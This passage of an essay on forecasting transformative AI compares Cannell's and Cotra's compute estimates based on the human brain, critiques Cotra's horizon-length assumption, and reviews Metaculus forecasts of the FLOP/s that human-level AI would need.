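GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3e23 FLOP to train, and Cannell estimated 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP for the language areas of a human brain. He attributed the difference to a tradeoff between network size and length of training. In his view, the brain uses a very large network that learns a lot from each example, while developers have plenty of text but limited memory, so they use smaller networks and train them for longer.

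### Cotra's much larger totals

Ajeya Cotra started from about the same brain figure in 2020 but reached totals of about 1e30, 1e33 and 1e36 FLOP for training a network that takes roughly as much computation to run as a brain. She extrapolated from experiments showing that larger networks need more examples to estimate how many a network of that size would need. She then multiplied by what she called the horizon length, which is how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback comes within seconds or minutes, the total is about 1e30. If it takes far longer, as when the network learns to run a business, the total rises to 1e33 or 1e36.

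At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain would need 32 million years to perform the computation in Cotra's lowest total and 32 trillion years for her highest, far longer than a human childhood. She also considered the lifetime figure but gave it little weight. She based her totals on the training methods of 2020 and expected better methods to reduce them. Her median date for AI that transforms the economy was around 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to about 2040.

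Cannell objected that the method fails when applied to the past, because it would have predicted that computers in 2022 were nowhere near matching primate vision. A defender answered that less cautious inputs would make the same model predict transformative AI in the 2020s. If so, the model's predictions depend mostly on the judgement of whoever chooses the inputs.

The horizon length now looks like the weakest part of Cotra's estimate. A language model gets feedback after every token, because each guess can be compared immediately with the real text. Developers then add a shorter stage of training on whole tasks. Mistral's three extra weeks of such training produced a large improvement without multiplying the computation used in earlier training a thousandfold. However, a computer could quickly check the results of most of these tasks, and Cotra's longer horizons may still matter for skills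 where results take months to appear. Mistral Large 4 used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in her lowest total. It does far more than one would expect if useful work on long tasks needed anything close to 1e30 FLOP, though it isn't the transformative AI she was forecasting.

### What forecasters expected

The forecasting site Metaculus asks how many FLOP/s an AI with human-level abilities will need five years after someone first demonstrates one. In 2021 the median answer was 6.2e17. By early 2023 the median among 108 forecasters had fallen to 3e17.

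Byrnes thought the 2023 figure was at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that forecasters were imagining larger versions of the programs of the day, without important improvements in method. 3e17 FLOP/s would run 60,000 copies of Mistral Large 4 at 50 tokens a second each. Human-level AI might need that much if its abilities depend on constantly processing detailed video, since the essay's figure for a humanoid's senses happens to be the same. That amount looks much too high for work done in text.
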